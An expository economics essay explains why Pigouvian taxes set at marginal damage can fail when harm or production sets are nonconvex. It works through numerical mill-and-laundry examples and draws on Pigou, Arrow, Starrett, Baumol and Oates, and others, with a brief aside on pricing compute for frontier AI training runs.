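# Nonconvex externalities and the limits of marginal-damage pricing

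## What a marginal-damage price does and why convexity matters

A Pigouvian price is a tax or tradable-permit price on each unit of a harmful activity, equal to the harm done by the last unit. Economists commonly recommend such prices for pollution because a polluter who has to pay for the harm has a reason to weigh it against the gain. The recommendation assumes convexity, a condition on the shape of the harm and the gain. Without convexity, such a price can drive out an activity worth keeping or hold an economy at an outcome far worse than the best available.

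The name comes from the English economist Arthur Pigou, who studied what are now called externalities, the costs or benefits to others that an activity's price does not include. *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920, gives examples of his "uncharged disservices". Rabbits from one landowner's game preserve overrun the neighbour's land, a new factory spoils a residential street, and chimney smoke dirties washing and makes people burn more artificial light. The factory owner weighs only private gain against private cost, and neither includes the harm from the smoke. Pigou proposed taxing activities that cause such harm and paying a bounty for those that provide unpaid benefits. He thought the British petrol duty, whose proceeds went to the roads, was a very incomplete application of this principle. Most of the analysis had already appeared in his *Wealth and Welfare* of 1912. Medema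 (2020) notes that the phrase "Pigovian tradition" dates only from 1960, when Ronald Coase used it.

The damage function relates total harm to the total amount of the harmful activity. Marginal damage, the slope of that function, is the extra harm from one more small unit of the activity. The Pigouvian price is a price per unit equal to marginal damage at the best outcome. If smoke harms many people, marginal damage is the sum of the extra harm to each of them. Hammond (1997), in *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure*, defines the "Pigou price" this way and points out that it is the same for every emitter, since a given amount of smoke released at a given place does the same damage whoever releases it.

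### A case where the price works

Suppose one firm emits e units of smoke. Emitting spares it the expense of cleaner methods, for a monetary gain of 10e − e²/2. Its marginal gain is 10 − e, so each further unit is worth a little less to it than the one before. The damage to everyone else is e²/2, so marginal damage is e.

With no tax, the firm emits until another unit is worth nothing to it, at e = 10. It gains 50 and the neighbours lose 50, so the net benefit to society is zero. Net benefit is highest where the value of another unit to the firm equals the harm it does, so 10 − e = e and e = 5. The Pigouvian price is the marginal damage at that level, which is 5.

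| Emissions | Firm's gain | Damage | Net gain to society | Tax at 5 per unit | Firm's gain after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 18 | 2 | 16 | 10 | 8 |
| 5 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 25 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 8 | 48 | 32 | 16 | 40 | 8 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

A firm that pays 5 for each unit does best at e = 5, which is also where society does best. The regulator needs to know the right price but does not have to give the firm any orders. The tax bill is 25, twice the damage of 12.5, because the firm pays for every unit at the rate of the last and most harmful one. The excess is not a loss to society because the government receives it. The firm keeps 12.5, the treasury collects 25, and the neighbours lose 12.5, for a net gain of 25. The excess is still a burden on the firm, which matters if the firm can close.

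The price has to equal marginal damage at the best level of emissions, which is usually not the level at which the regulator first measures it. William Baumol and Wallace Oates's *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment* (1971) describes a factory whose next unit of output does 50 cents of damage today but would do only 20 cents once the factory had installed the right smoke controls. The correct tax is 20 cents, and a tax of 50 cents would cut the smoke too far. In the example above, a regulator who measured marginal damage at the untaxed emissions level of 10 and set the tax at 10 would stop the firm from emitting at all, and society's net gain would be zero, the same as with no tax.

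Baumol and Oates warned that a regulator who repeatedly remeasures damage and corrects the tax may not reach the optimum. This happens even in the well-behaved example. With the firm at zero, marginal damage is zero, so the regulator drops the tax, the firm returns to 10, and the cycle starts again. The regulator can avoid this cycle by moving the tax only halfway towards the newly measured damage, which brings the firm to 5 in one step. This fix is possible because e = 5 is the only level at which the tax equals the measured damage.

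### Convex functions, convex sets and price lines

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. In algebra, for any two levels x and y and any fraction t between 0 and 1,

f(tx + (1 − t)y) ≤ t f(x) + (1 − t) f(y).

A smooth curve is convex if its slope never falls as the activity grows. The damage e²/2 is convex. It is 0 at emissions of 0 and 50 at emissions of 10, which average 25, but only 12.5 at the midpoint of 5. Damage is nonconvex if its slope falls somewhere. The firm's gain in the example is concave, meaning that its slope never rises.

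The word has a related meaning for sets. A set C is convex if it contains every mixture of any two of its members:

if x and y are in C, then tx + (1 − t)y is in C, for every t between 0 and 1.

A hexagon is convex, but a kidney shape is not, because a straight line from one lobe to the other passes outside the shape. Both examples appear in Ryan Tibshirani's lecture slides *Convexity I*. Convex functions and convex sets are related because the points on or above the graph of a convex function form a convex set, as do the points on or below the graph of a concave function.

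On a graph with the firm's emissions, e, on the horizontal axis and its gain before tax on the vertical axis, the firm can reach any point on or under the gain curve. At a tax of 5 per unit, all the points that leave the firm with the same amount after tax lie on a line with slope 5. The firm does best on the highest such line that touches the area it can reach. In the example, that line is 12.5 + 5e. It touches the gain curve at e = 5 and lies above it everywhere else, so emitting 5 units is the firm's best choice. A price supports an outcome if everyone, facing that price and free to choose any amount including zero, chooses that outcome.

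Through any point on the edge of a convex set, one can draw a line (in more dimensions, a plane) that has the entire set on one side. This is a standard theorem, which Tibshirani states. No such line exists at a point where the edge curves inward. Suppose a firm gains e² from emissions e, up to a ceiling of 10, so that each unit is worth more to it than the last. At e = 5 the slope of the gain is 10, and a tax of 10 per unit makes the slopes match. But the firm then gains 25 and pays 50, a loss of 25, whereas it would break even at either 0 or 10. The point where the slopes match is therefore its worst choice. Any tax below 10 sends the firm to the ceiling and any tax above 10 sends it to zero, so no price per unit will keep it at 5.

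A price can also fail to bring about the efficient outcome even when the curvature near that point is right. If the original firm must pay a fixed cost of 20 to operate at all, operating at e = 5 is still worthwhile for society, with a net gain of 25 − 20 = 5. The tax of 5 still equals marginal damage, and no small change in emissions would help the firm. But its gain after tax is 12.5 − 20 = −7.5, so it closes. Hammond illustrates the same problem with a producer that gets no output until it has used a minimum amount of an input. At the price given by the slope at the efficient point, the producer's most profitable plan is to produce nothing.

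### Three tests for a marginal-damage price

These examples suggest three things to ask of any price set at marginal damage.

1. The small-change test: at the best outcome, no small change in the activity pays.
2. The free-choice test: the taxpayer's best choice overall, with zero among the options, is that same outcome.
3. The resting-point test: there is no other outcome at which the economy would also come to rest if the regulator set the tax at the marginal damage found there.

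The one-firm example passes them all. The version with a fixed cost passes the small-change test and fails the free-choice test.

Convexity is enough to pass all three, and the reason takes only a few lines. Write B(e) for the firm's gain and D(e) for the damage, and let p be their common slope at the level e* where the two slopes meet. If B is concave, its graph never rises above the straight line that touches it at e*:

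B(e) ≤ B(e*) + p(e − e*).

If D is convex, its graph never falls below the line that touches it there:

D(e) ≥ D(e*) + p(e − e*).

Rearranging the line for B gives B(e) − pe ≤ B(e*) − pe*. A firm that pays p per unit therefore does at least as well at e* as at any other level, including zero, which is the free-choice test. Subtracting the line for D from the line for B gives B(e) − D(e) ≤ B(e*) − D(e*), so e* is also the best level for society. This holds wherever the slopes are equal, so no resting point is inferior. If both curves have a straight stretch with the same slope, there may be several resting points, all equally good. In the example, the value of the next unit falls steadily from 10 while the harm it does rises steadily from 0, so the two lines cross only once.

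The two inequalities serve different purposes. The free-choice test depends on the firm's own gain, because a firm that pays a fixed amount per unit has no reason to consider the damage function. If marginal damage falls somewhere, a firm with a concave gain will still choose the best level when it faces the right price. But marginal gain and marginal damage may then be equal at more than one level, so a regulator who finds them equal cannot conclude that the level is the best one. Baumol and Oates expressed a similar reservation about their own scheme, which sets a pollution target and adjusts the tax until emissions meet it. They wrote that revising the target whenever marginal benefits exceed marginal costs would lead to the Pigouvian result, "at least if the optimal solution were unique".

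Economists call the equality of marginal gain and marginal damage a first-order condition. On its own, it shows only that a very small change would have almost no effect on net gain. The best outcome must satisfy it unless that outcome lies at an extreme such as zero. A local optimum, which no small change improves but a large change might, also satisfies it. So does a local minimum, where net gain is lower than at nearby points, such as e = 5 for the firm with the gain of e².

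Pigou was aware of this. In an earlier chapter of the same book he allowed that production might become cheaper per unit as it grew, or that people might acquire a taste for a product by using it. Several arrangements of an economy's resources could then satisfy the marginal condition, each a "relative maximum". He compared these maxima to hilltops, only one of which is the highest, and added that a point near the top of the highest hill may be higher than any other summit. An economy that violates the marginal condition can thus be better off than one that meets it. He concluded that a temporary bounty might sometimes be justified, to jolt industry off a lower summit so that it could settle on the highest.

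Laffont (1975), in *Note historique sur les effets externes*, reads Pigou as proposing taxes that bring about the first-order conditions, under assumptions that make those conditions sufficient, including a single maximum. He describes the later tradition as largely oral and Pigou's own thinking as much more nuanced. That seems right given Pigou's remarks about hilltops, although Pigou did not repeat his warning about them where he proposed the taxes.

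The same reasoning extends from one firm to a whole economy. Hammond sets out a scheme in which everyone who causes an externality pays the Pigou price and everyone who suffers from it receives compensation at a personal rate, equal to the marginal damage to that person. The usual theorems about competitive markets then hold again, including the one that markets can reach any efficient outcome (one in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing) if the government first redistributes wealth suitably. Hammond therefore holds that externalities alone do not prevent efficiency. However, this theorem requires convex production possibilities and convex preferences, and he sees a "serious snag" there. Starrett (1972), in *Fundamental nonconvexities in the theory of externalities*, argued that harmful externalities violate this requirement almost by their nature, because the harm to a victim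 must level off at some point. Murty (2010) concluded that with such nonconvexities an equilibrium under Pigouvian taxes may be inefficient.

This raises the questions of when the tests fail, how badly they fail, and whether a single frontier training run passes them. A frontier training run is the computation that produces an AI model at least as capable as any then existing. Such runs could be charged by the operation, since developers can count the compute they use in floating-point operations (FLOP). But a price per operation is a Pigouvian price only if it equals the marginal damage at the best outcome. A developer may have to complete a run in full or not do it at all, and the harm from AI may jump at some threshold of capability instead of growing smoothly with each operation.

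## Starrett's argument that harm to a victim must level off

An economy can deal with an externality by taxing it or by creating the missing market for it. Arrow (1969), in *The Organization of Economic Activity*, described a version of the second remedy with a separate price for every effect of one person's actions on another. Starrett objected in 1972 that such markets break down when the effect is harmful, because a victim who can close down or move away can suffer only a limited loss. This limit is also a problem for a Pigouvian price.

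### Arrow's markets for external effects

Arrow started from two conditions behind the standard theorems about competitive markets. The first is that preferences and production possibilities are convex, and the second, which he called the universality of markets, is that people and firms buy or sell, at a price, everything that affects them. If markets are universal, any competitive equilibrium is efficient, even without convexity. Convexity guarantees that an equilibrium exists, and the theorem Hammond used, about reaching any efficient outcome, also depends on it.

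An externality violates universality because the victim of smoke does not choose an amount of smoke at a price. Arrow addressed this by redefining the commodities. In his model, n people consume m goods, and anyone's consumption may affect anyone else. He treats the effect on person j of person i's consumption of good k as a separate commodity. This makes n²m commodities, or 18 for three people and two goods. Consuming a good is then like producing n outputs from one input, one output for each person.

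At an efficient outcome, each person's price for each effect equals its marginal value to that person. For any one act, these personal prices add up to q, the ordinary price of the good:

P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ = q.

The price of a harmful effect is negative. Suppose a good costs 5 to supply and one person's use of it causes a neighbour marginal harm of 2. The neighbour's price is −2, so the user's price has to be 7 to cover both the supply cost and the harm. The extra 2 is the Pigouvian price, and in Arrow's scheme market trading would produce it without a regulator.

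Arrow concluded that externalities "can be regarded as ordinary commodities" to which the usual theory applies. He saw two practical obstacles. Sellers must be able to exclude people who do not pay, but nobody can supply clean air to one city resident and withhold it from the next. Each new commodity also has only one buyer and one seller, so competition does not move the price towards equilibrium. Berta (2017), in *On the definition of externality as a missing market*, lists the lack of competitors and Starrett's objection as the well-known problems with this approach. Starrett's objection is more basic because it applies even if both sides take the price as given. Arrow's approach creates a market for every externality, but convexity is lost when the externality is harmful.

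### Why damage cannot be convex at every level

Suppose a laundry earns 40 in clean air and loses 10 for each unit of smoke from a nearby steel mill. At 4 units it earns nothing, so it closes, and more smoke does it no further harm. Marginal damage therefore drops from 10 to zero at 4 units, which makes the damage function nonconvex.

The general argument does not depend on these numbers. Let π(z) be the most a victim can earn when z units of smoke reach it. The three assumptions are that some increase in smoke lowers profit, so π(b) < π(a) for some a < b; that the victim can close at any time, at a cost of at most F; and that the amount of smoke has no upper limit.

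1. Between a and b the victim loses on average s = (π(a) − π(b))/(b − a) per unit of smoke, and s is positive.
2. If π were concave, its slope could never rise. Beyond b, profit would therefore have to keep falling by at least s per unit, so that π(z) ≤ π(b) − s(z − b).
3. Once z exceeds b + (π(b) + F)/s, the right-hand side is below −F. But the victim can always close and lose only F, so π(z) is never below −F.

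The contradiction means that profit is not concave in the smoke. Damage is π(0) − π(z), so it is not convex. Damage can never exceed π(0) + F, but a convex function that rises anywhere keeps rising without limit.

The standard theorems require a convex set of possible production plans, and the laundry's set fails this requirement in the same way. The laundry can earn 40 with no smoke and nothing with 1,000 units. A convex set would also contain a mixture of 99% of the first plan and 1% of the second, which earns 39.6 with 10 units of smoke. A real laundry would have closed long before smoke reached that level. If the second plan had a million units of smoke instead, the mixture with 10 units would earn within a thousandth of 40. Convexity would therefore imply that smoke does almost no harm.

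The argument does not apply to beneficial externalities, because a concave function can rise and then level off, but once it starts to fall it must keep falling. An orchard may gain less and less from each extra hive of a neighbour's bees, and its profit is still concave.

Starrett applied the point to people's preferences as well as to firms. Noguchi and Zame cite him for the view that the usual assumption of convex preferences is especially doubtful when one person's consumption affects another. A resident who can move away has a way to escape the smoke much like the laundry's, at the cost of moving.

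The proof does not show where harm levels off. If the steel mill could never emit more than 4 units, the laundry's damage would rise in a straight line over the whole relevant range, and a tax of 10 would work as well as in the convex case. The argument also requires a limit on the loss, which would exist in a catastrophe if everything at stake has a finite value.

An externality is "separable" when the victim's total cost is the sum of a cost that depends only on the pollution and a cost that depends only on the victim's own output. Marginal damage is then the same however much the victim produces, and some writers had argued that this made Pigouvian taxes particularly simple to compute. Montgomery, in the Caltech working paper *Separability, Externalities, and Competitive Equilibrium*, found that most of this literature had ignored the possibility of shutdown. If a firm can close instead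 of running at a loss, every production function that gives rise to a separable externality has a nonconvex part.

Suppose, for example, that z units of smoke cost the laundry 2.5z² whatever its volume of washing. Smoke reduces the laundry's profit without changing its most profitable volume, so the laundry washes as much as before. Damage is convex up to 4 units of smoke, with marginal damage rising steadily from 0 to 20. At 4 units the smoke costs 40, which is the laundry's entire profit. With any more smoke, the laundry closes, its output drops straight to zero, and marginal damage drops from 20 to 0.

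### The market in smoke rights

If the earlier laundry that loses 10 per unit of smoke owns the right to clean air, the steel mill must buy one right from it for each unit it emits. The mill gains from emitting up to 12 units but not from emitting more.

At a price of 1 per right, selling 4 rights would bring the laundry 4 and cost it its whole profit of 40. Once it has closed, each further right it sells brings in another 1 at no cost. Selling 40 rights would make up for the lost profit, and every right beyond that would be a gain, so there is no number at which the laundry would want to stop.

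The same happens at any positive price p. Selling more than 40/p rights earns the laundry more than clean air would, and each further right adds to its profit. At a price of 0 the laundry sells none, because it would lose 10 on each of the first 4 rights and earn nothing on the rest. The mill wants 12 rights at a price of 0 and never more than 12 at any price. No price clears the market, because the laundry offers too few rights at a price of 0 and too many at any price above 0.

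Economists can often disregard nonconvexities in ordinary markets. Arrow reported that the standard results remain approximately true as long as no indivisibility is large relative to the economy. This result helps little here, because the right to send smoke onto this laundry has only one seller, whose all-or-nothing choice cannot average out with the choices of others.

### The tax in the same example

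A regulator now replaces the market in rights with a tax on smoke equal to the marginal damage the regulator measures. The mill gains a constant amount from each unit of smoke up to 12. The table gives the combined gain of the mill and laundry for two versions of the mill. It leaves out the tax, which only moves money from the mill to the treasury.

| Smoke | Laundry's profit | Harm from the next unit | Total if the mill gains 3 a unit | Total if the mill gains 8 a unit |
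|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 26 | 36 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 32 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 64 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 96 |

If the mill gains 3 a unit, the best outcome is clean air, with a total of 40 against 36. Suppose that the mill was there first and already emits 12 units. The laundry is closed, so one more or one fewer unit does not affect it, and the regulator measures a marginal damage of 0. The regulator therefore sets the tax at 0, the mill keeps emitting 12 units, and society stays at the worse outcome. There may also be no visible victim if the site where a laundry could have operated is empty.

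If the mill gains 8 from each unit of smoke, the best outcome is 12 units of smoke and no laundry, which yields a total of 96, compared with 40 from the laundry and clean air. Suppose the regulator measures marginal damage while the air is clean and the laundry is running. Marginal damage is then 10, and at a tax of 10 the mill would lose 2 on every unit, so it emits nothing. The tax blocks a net gain of 56. The efficient outcome would not make everyone better off, because the laundry would lose 40, but the mill's gain would be more than twice that loss.

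In both versions, zero smoke with a tax of 10 and 12 units with a tax of 0 are resting points. Each is a local optimum, and the outcomes between them are worse than at least one of the two. Repeated measurement does not help the regulator, because the marginal damage it measures at either point equals the tax already in place. A fixed rule about where to start is also unreliable, since starting with no tax gives the right answer only when the mill gains 8 a unit, and starting from clean air only when it gains 3.

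The true Pigouvian tax still passes the free-choice test, because it supports the best outcome in both versions. If the regulator knows that clean air is best, a tax of 10 keeps the mill at zero emissions, and if it knows that 12 units are best, a tax of 0 leaves the mill there. But the regulator can't find the best outcome from the harm done by the next unit. It has to compare the mill's total gain with the laundry's total loss of 40. A single charge of 40 for permission to emit would let the mill make that comparison itself.

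### Limiting the number of rights

Boyd and Conley (1997), in *Fundamental nonconvexities in Arrovian markets and a Coasian solution to the problem*, accepted that Arrow's markets fail when there are harmful externalities, but blamed the way those markets work. The laundry can sell a million rights to pollute the air around one building, though no steel mill could use that many, whereas a landowner cannot sell more land than they own. Boyd and Conley built a model that treats property rights explicitly, in which nonconvexities are not fundamental. They proved the usual efficiency theorems for what they call a Coasian equilibrium, after Coase's work on bargaining over property rights. Ericson and Kung (2012), in *Fundamental Non-Convexity and Externalities*, describe the central change as an upper bound on the pollution rights that anyone owns.

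Limiting the number of rights helps in the laundry example. Suppose the laundry owns 12 rights. It still prefers to sell none or all, because the first few cost it 10 each and the rest cost it nothing. It sells all 12 if they bring in more than 40, which requires a price above 3.33. If the mill gains 3 per unit, any price between 3 and 3.33 clears the market with no trade, and the air stays clean. If the mill gains 8 per unit, any price between 3.33 and 8 clears the market with all 12 rights sold. Both outcomes are efficient, and in the second the laundry's owner makes more by selling the rights and closing than by staying open.

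But the result depends on the bound. In the next table, the mill still gains 8 a unit, and only the number of rights the laundry owns changes.

| Rights owned by the laundry | Price that clears the market | Smoke | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 to 10 | 0 | 40 |
| 6 | 8 | 6 | 48 |
| 12 | 3.33 to 8 | 12 | 96 |
| 20 | none | – | – |

With 4 rights, the laundry would need at least 10 for each to make up for closing, and the mill will pay no more than 8. With 20 rights, the laundry wants to sell either none or all of them, and the mill has no use for 8 of them. Crone (1983) gives a similar example in *Transferable Discharge Permits and the Control of Stationary Source Air Pollution*. If pollution makes the production sets of non-polluters nonconvex and they can trade permits, the outcome depends on how many permits the authorities issue and may not be the best. The authorities therefore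 have to know roughly what the best outcome is before they set the number, even though the market was meant to reveal it.

Even with 12 rights, there is not always a price that clears the market. Suppose that the mill's gain is 12z − z²/2, so that the first units are worth almost 12 and the last almost nothing. The best outcome is still 12 units of smoke, which gives a total of 72. At 3.33, the only price at which the laundry is willing to sell either none or all, the mill wants about 8.7 rights. At higher prices the mill wants fewer and the laundry offers 12, and at lower prices the laundry offers none, so again no price clears the market.

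Limiting the rights removes the unlimited supply and can let the market work in favourable cases, but the laundry's profit is concave over the range that matters only if the limit is 4 or lower. Ericson and Kung similarly accept that a bound deals with Starrett's infinite sales, but they argue that a second nonconvexity remains, the inward curve in the frontier of what two such neighbours can jointly produce. They prove that, in an economy without a market in the external effect, a competitive equilibrium exists if every firm takes the externalities as given and faces convex choices in its own activities. This equilibrium need not be efficient. With no price on smoke, the mill that gains 3 a unit emits 12 units, which is inefficient.

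Limiting the number of rights does not improve the tax, because the regulator bases the tax on the harm to the laundry, and that harm does not depend on how many rights exist.

A market among polluters avoids the difficulty if someone else has already set the total amount of pollution. *The Use of Markets to Control Pollution* (Bergstrom, 1973) describes a scheme in which an authority issues a fixed number of pollution tickets and polluters trade them. Suppose that the total is 12 and that two mills receive 6 tickets each. The first gains 8 from each unit it emits and the second gains 3. At any price between 3 and 8, the second mill sells its tickets to the first, and their combined gain rises from 66 to 96. The laundry's profit depends only on the total, so the trade does not affect it and the shape of its damage curve is irrelevant. Bergstrom therefore judged that Starrett's nonconvexities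 are "not crucial" while the total stays fixed. They matter again if the market must also determine the total, and in the laundry's case the dispute is entirely about whether the total should be 0 or 12.

### Whether externality is to blame

Papandreou (2003), in *Externality, convexity and institutions*, went further than Boyd and Conley and argued that harmful externality has no special link with nonconvexity. He distinguished what an economy can physically do from what its institutions allow people to own and trade, and defined an externality as a mismatch between the two. On this view, Starrett's result depends on the peculiar institution of Arrow's markets, not on whether a harmful effect crosses from one owner to another.

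Changing the ownership in the example supports him. If one company owned both the mill and the laundry, there would be no externality, but the totals in the tax table would be the same. The company would still find that a little smoke is worse than none and that 12 units may be better than either, so it would compare no smoke with 12 units and pick the better one. Chavas, in *Coase Revisited*, showed more generally that efficient management of externalities remains consistent with maximising the combined profit of everyone involved, even with nonconvexity and transaction costs.

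Measuring clean air instead of smoke makes the case stronger. Of the 12 units of air that the mill could spoil, the laundry needs more than 8 to be clean before it earns anything, and each clean unit beyond 8 is worth 10. This is the same nonconvexity as in Hammond's minimum-input example. It arises wherever a business has a large fixed cost, with or without pollution.

Papandreou's reply therefore explains where the problem comes from, but it is less useful to a regulator. The laundry's damage levels off at 4 units under any institutions, and a tax equal to marginal damage depends on that physical fact. Shared ownership would solve the problem for a mill and one laundry, but thousands of households downwind cannot merge with the mill.

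### Prices and quantities together

Murty (2010), in *Externalities and fundamental nonconvexities*, analyzed the positions of Starrett and of Boyd and Conley in a single model. She separated public commodities that the economy can produce, such as smoke from making steel, from those that it cannot. She found nonconvexities when the harmful commodities are producible, but not when they are nonproducible, as in Boyd and Conley's framework. Both results can therefore be correct, and Starrett's is the relevant one for ordinary pollution.

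Murty restored efficiency where Pigouvian taxes fall short by using the economist Duncan Foley's "public competitive equilibrium". Private goods trade at prices as usual, but the level of each public commodity, such as total smoke, comes as a package with taxes and payments. A package is an equilibrium if there is no alternative that everyone would accept in its place.

In the first version of the example, the mill gains 3 a unit and is emitting 12 units. Someone proposes that the mill stop and that the laundry's owner pay it 38. The mill gives up 36 and receives 38, and the laundry reopens, earns 40 and pays 38. Both gain 2, so the old arrangement was not an equilibrium. In the second version, the mill gains 8 a unit and the air is clean. Someone proposes that the mill emit 12 units and pay the laundry's owner 60. The owner receives 60 instead of 40 and the mill keeps 36 of its 96, for a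 total gain of 56 that the tax had blocked. No proposal can overturn either efficient outcome, because the mill that gains 3 a unit could offer at most 36 for the right to emit, which is less than the laundry's 40, and the laundry could offer at most 40 to stop a mill that gains 96.

These proposals work because each specifies a quantity and compares two outcomes that are 12 units apart, whereas a per-unit price equal to marginal damage reflects only the damage from the next unit.

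The theorem describes where such a process would stop, but the process may not reach that point. Bergstrom pointed out that everyone affected receives the same total amount of pollution, so somebody has to reconcile their different wishes. Requiring unanimity also gives each of them a veto. Arrow discussed the same difficulty in assembling land for a large project, where the owner of any essential parcel can demand the entire net benefit and agreement may come late or never. The mill needs only one consent when it affects one laundry, but with a thousand households it would need a thousand consents for a package worth perhaps 56 in all.

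## Baumol, Bradford and Oates on production sets and wrong price signals

Starrett's argument concerns a single victim whose losses are limited. In *Detrimental Externalities and Non-Convexity of the Production Set* (1972), William Baumol and David Bradford showed that a related problem arises for a whole economy. If one industry harms another enough, society's production set is nonconvex, even if each industry's own technology is convex. The production set contains every combination of outputs that the economy can make with its resources, and its outer edge is the production frontier.

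Mallory (1988), in *La pollution est non convexe*, traces the debate to a 1964 article by Baumol. Baumol and Oates (2012), in *Detrimental externalities and nonconvexities in the production set* (the online edition of a chapter in their 1988 book *The Theory of Environmental Policy*), drew out the consequences for policy. They argue that society may have to choose among many local optima, that prices cannot change the shape of the production set, and that prices may direct the economy away from the best outcome.

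### Two industries and one labour force

Suppose steel mills and laundries share a labour force of l = 50 units. Making s units of steel takes s²/2 units of labour. Washing q units of laundry takes q²/2 in clean air, plus w·s·q to wash off the smoke from the mills, where w measures the intensity of the harm.

For any given amount of smoke, each industry's labour requirement is a convex function of its own output. Together they use all the labour when

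s² + 2wsq + q² = 2l = 100,

which is the equation of the frontier. Its shape is easier to see in terms of total output, u = s + q, and the difference between the two outputs, v = s − q:

(1 + w)u² + (1 − w)v² = 4l = 200.

If w is below 1, both terms on the left are positive and the frontier is part of an ellipse, which bulges outward. If w is 1, the second term vanishes and the frontier is the straight line s + q = 10. If w is above 1, the second term is negative, so total output u must be larger when the two outputs differ more, and the frontier curves inward. The production set is therefore convex only if w is at most 1.

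| Intensity of harm, w | Output of each good when the two are equal | Total | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.07 | 14.14 | bulges outward |
| 0.5 | 5.77 | 11.55 | bulges outward |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | straight |
| 2 | 4.08 | 8.16 | curves inward |

The ends of the frontier are the same in every row. An economy that makes only steel has no laundries to harm, and an economy that makes only laundry has no smoke, so each produces 10 units whatever the value of w. The harm lowers output only when the economy makes both goods. If the harm is strong enough, the middle of the frontier falls below the straight line between its ends.

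With linear technology, the frontier is already straight without the harm, so any harm at all is enough. Suppose that a unit of either good takes one unit of labour, that there are 10 units of labour, and that smoke adds w·s·q to the laundries' needs as before. The frontier is then

q = (10 − s)/(1 + ws),

and its slope becomes less steep as s increases whenever w is positive. At w = 0.01, an economy that makes 5 units of steel can make 4.76 units of laundry instead of 5. In a model of this type, as Baumol and Oates put it, "any detrimental externalities, however minor, can produce a nonconvexity". The cost of such a minor nonconvexity is also minor. If both goods sell for 1, the mixed economy loses 0.24 out of 10 compared with making only one good.

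The first model also shows that this result differs from Starrett's, because his nonconvexity can exist in an economy whose production set is convex. At any w above zero, enough smoke will close the laundries, so their profit levels off and a market in smoke rights has the problem he described. But the mills' own rising labour costs keep society's production set convex until w passes 1.

### The worst point can meet the marginal conditions

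Suppose the economy sells both goods abroad at fixed prices and the smoke stays within the country. The best outcome is then the one with the greatest total value.

Let w be 2 and let each good sell for 1. When the economy makes 4.08 units of each, one more unit of steel takes 12.25 units of labour, counting both the mills' own labour and the extra work for the laundries. One more unit of laundry also takes 12.25. Since the prices are also equal, every first-order condition holds. A tax of 0.67 on each unit of steel equals the marginal damage, and at that tax neither industry wants to change its output.

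The balanced output is worth 8.16, the lowest value on the frontier, while making only steel or only laundry would yield 10. If the economy makes one more unit of steel and gives up the laundry this requires, the total value rises to 8.24, and it keeps rising until the economy makes only steel.

The balanced point therefore meets the first-order conditions but fails the small-change test. The regulator would have to check the curvature of the frontier to discover this.

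### The all-steel trap

Now suppose laundry sells for 1.2 and steel still sells for 1. Making only laundry yields 12 and making only steel yields 10, so the best outcome is to make only laundry.

If the economy makes 10 units of steel and no laundry, the last unit of steel takes 10 units of labour and sells for 1, so a unit of labour earns 0.1. The first unit of laundry would take 20 units of labour, because each unit of steel adds 2 to the labour it needs. It would sell for 1.2, which pays for only 12 units of labour, so no laundry opens. With no laundry to harm, the regulator finds no damage and sets the tax on steel at 0, and the economy continues to make only steel.

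An economy with no tax also ends up there, because the mills ignore the smoke and bid up wages until the laundries cannot cover their costs. So the regulator can get stuck there without making a mistake or starting from an unusual position.

The table below gives the outcome at several taxes. At each tax, the mills expand until the labour for one more unit costs as much as they earn from selling it after tax, and the laundries do the same given the smoke they face. Wages adjust until everyone has work. The value of output leaves out the tax, which the government collects and can return.

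| Tax per unit of steel | Steel | Laundry | Value of output | Marginal damage of steel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 6.02 | 2.41 | 8.91 | 0.40 |
| 0.53 | 5.26 | 3.01 | 8.87 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 | 4.08 | 4.08 | 8.98 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 1.74 | 6.96 | 10.10 | 1.60 |
| 1 or more | 0 | 10 | 12 | 2.40 |

The economy has three resting points, where the tax equals the marginal damage that the regulator measures: all steel with a tax of 0, all laundry with a tax of 2.40, and a mixture with a tax of 0.53. The mixture is the worst outcome on the frontier, and the economy would stay there as long as the regulator held the tax at 0.53.

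A regulator who sets the tax equal to the latest measured damage will leave the mixture after any small disturbance. Which industry closes depends on whether the tax starts above or below 0.53. From a tax of 0.5, the regulator measures a damage of 0.40 and lowers the tax to 0.4. The laundries close, the measured damage falls to 0, and the regulator lowers the tax to 0. From a tax of 0.6, the regulator measures 0.80, raises the tax to 0.8, measures 1.60, and raises the tax again, and the mills close.

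Moving the tax only halfway towards the measured damage doesn't help here, although it fixed a similar problem in the single-firm case. Starting from 0.5, the tax falls to 0.45 and then to about 0.33, and the laundries close as before. The measured damage changes faster than the tax does, so even half steps move the economy away from the mixture.

This is what Baumol and Oates meant when they wrote that prices may give "the wrong signals". At a tax of 0.5, the measured damage is correct for one more unit of steel, but a regulator who acts on it will lower the tax and move the economy away from the outcome worth 12. Measured damage has fallen because fewer laundries remain to be harmed, not because steel has become less harmful.

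Modest taxes also do badly. A tax of up to 0.4 does not change output in the all-steel economy. A tax of 0.5 moves the economy in the right direction by cutting steel production by 40%, but it lowers the value of output from 10 to 8.91. The value of output rises above its all-steel level only once the tax is close to 0.8. In the chapter before their discussion of production sets, Baumol and Oates had cast doubt on the conventional wisdom about which way to change output when there is an externality. The example suggests that the size of the change matters too, since a small move towards the best outcome can lower the value of output.

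As with the single mill and laundry, the true Pigouvian price, here 2.40, supports the best outcome. But a regulator in the all-steel economy cannot find that price by measuring damage and must instead estimate the value of an industry that does not yet exist.

The government cannot remove the trap with a different price, either, because prices and taxes affect where on the frontier an economy ends up but do not change the frontier itself, whose shape Baumol and Oates called essentially a technological matter. Better smoke filters that brought w below 1 would make the frontier bulge outward, and the marginal conditions would then identify the best outcome.

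### How many local optima there are

With two industries, there are at most two local optima, one at each end of the frontier, but more industries bring more optima. Suppose that ten industries each need half the square of their output in labour, that the industries in every pair harm each other with intensity 2, and that all ten goods sell for 1. Making 10 units of any single good is a local optimum, because the first unit of any other good would need 20 units of labour and its price would cover only 10. Any mixture can be improved by shifting labour from one of its industries to another, so this economy has ten local optima. If the prices differ slightly, there are still ten, but only one is the best.

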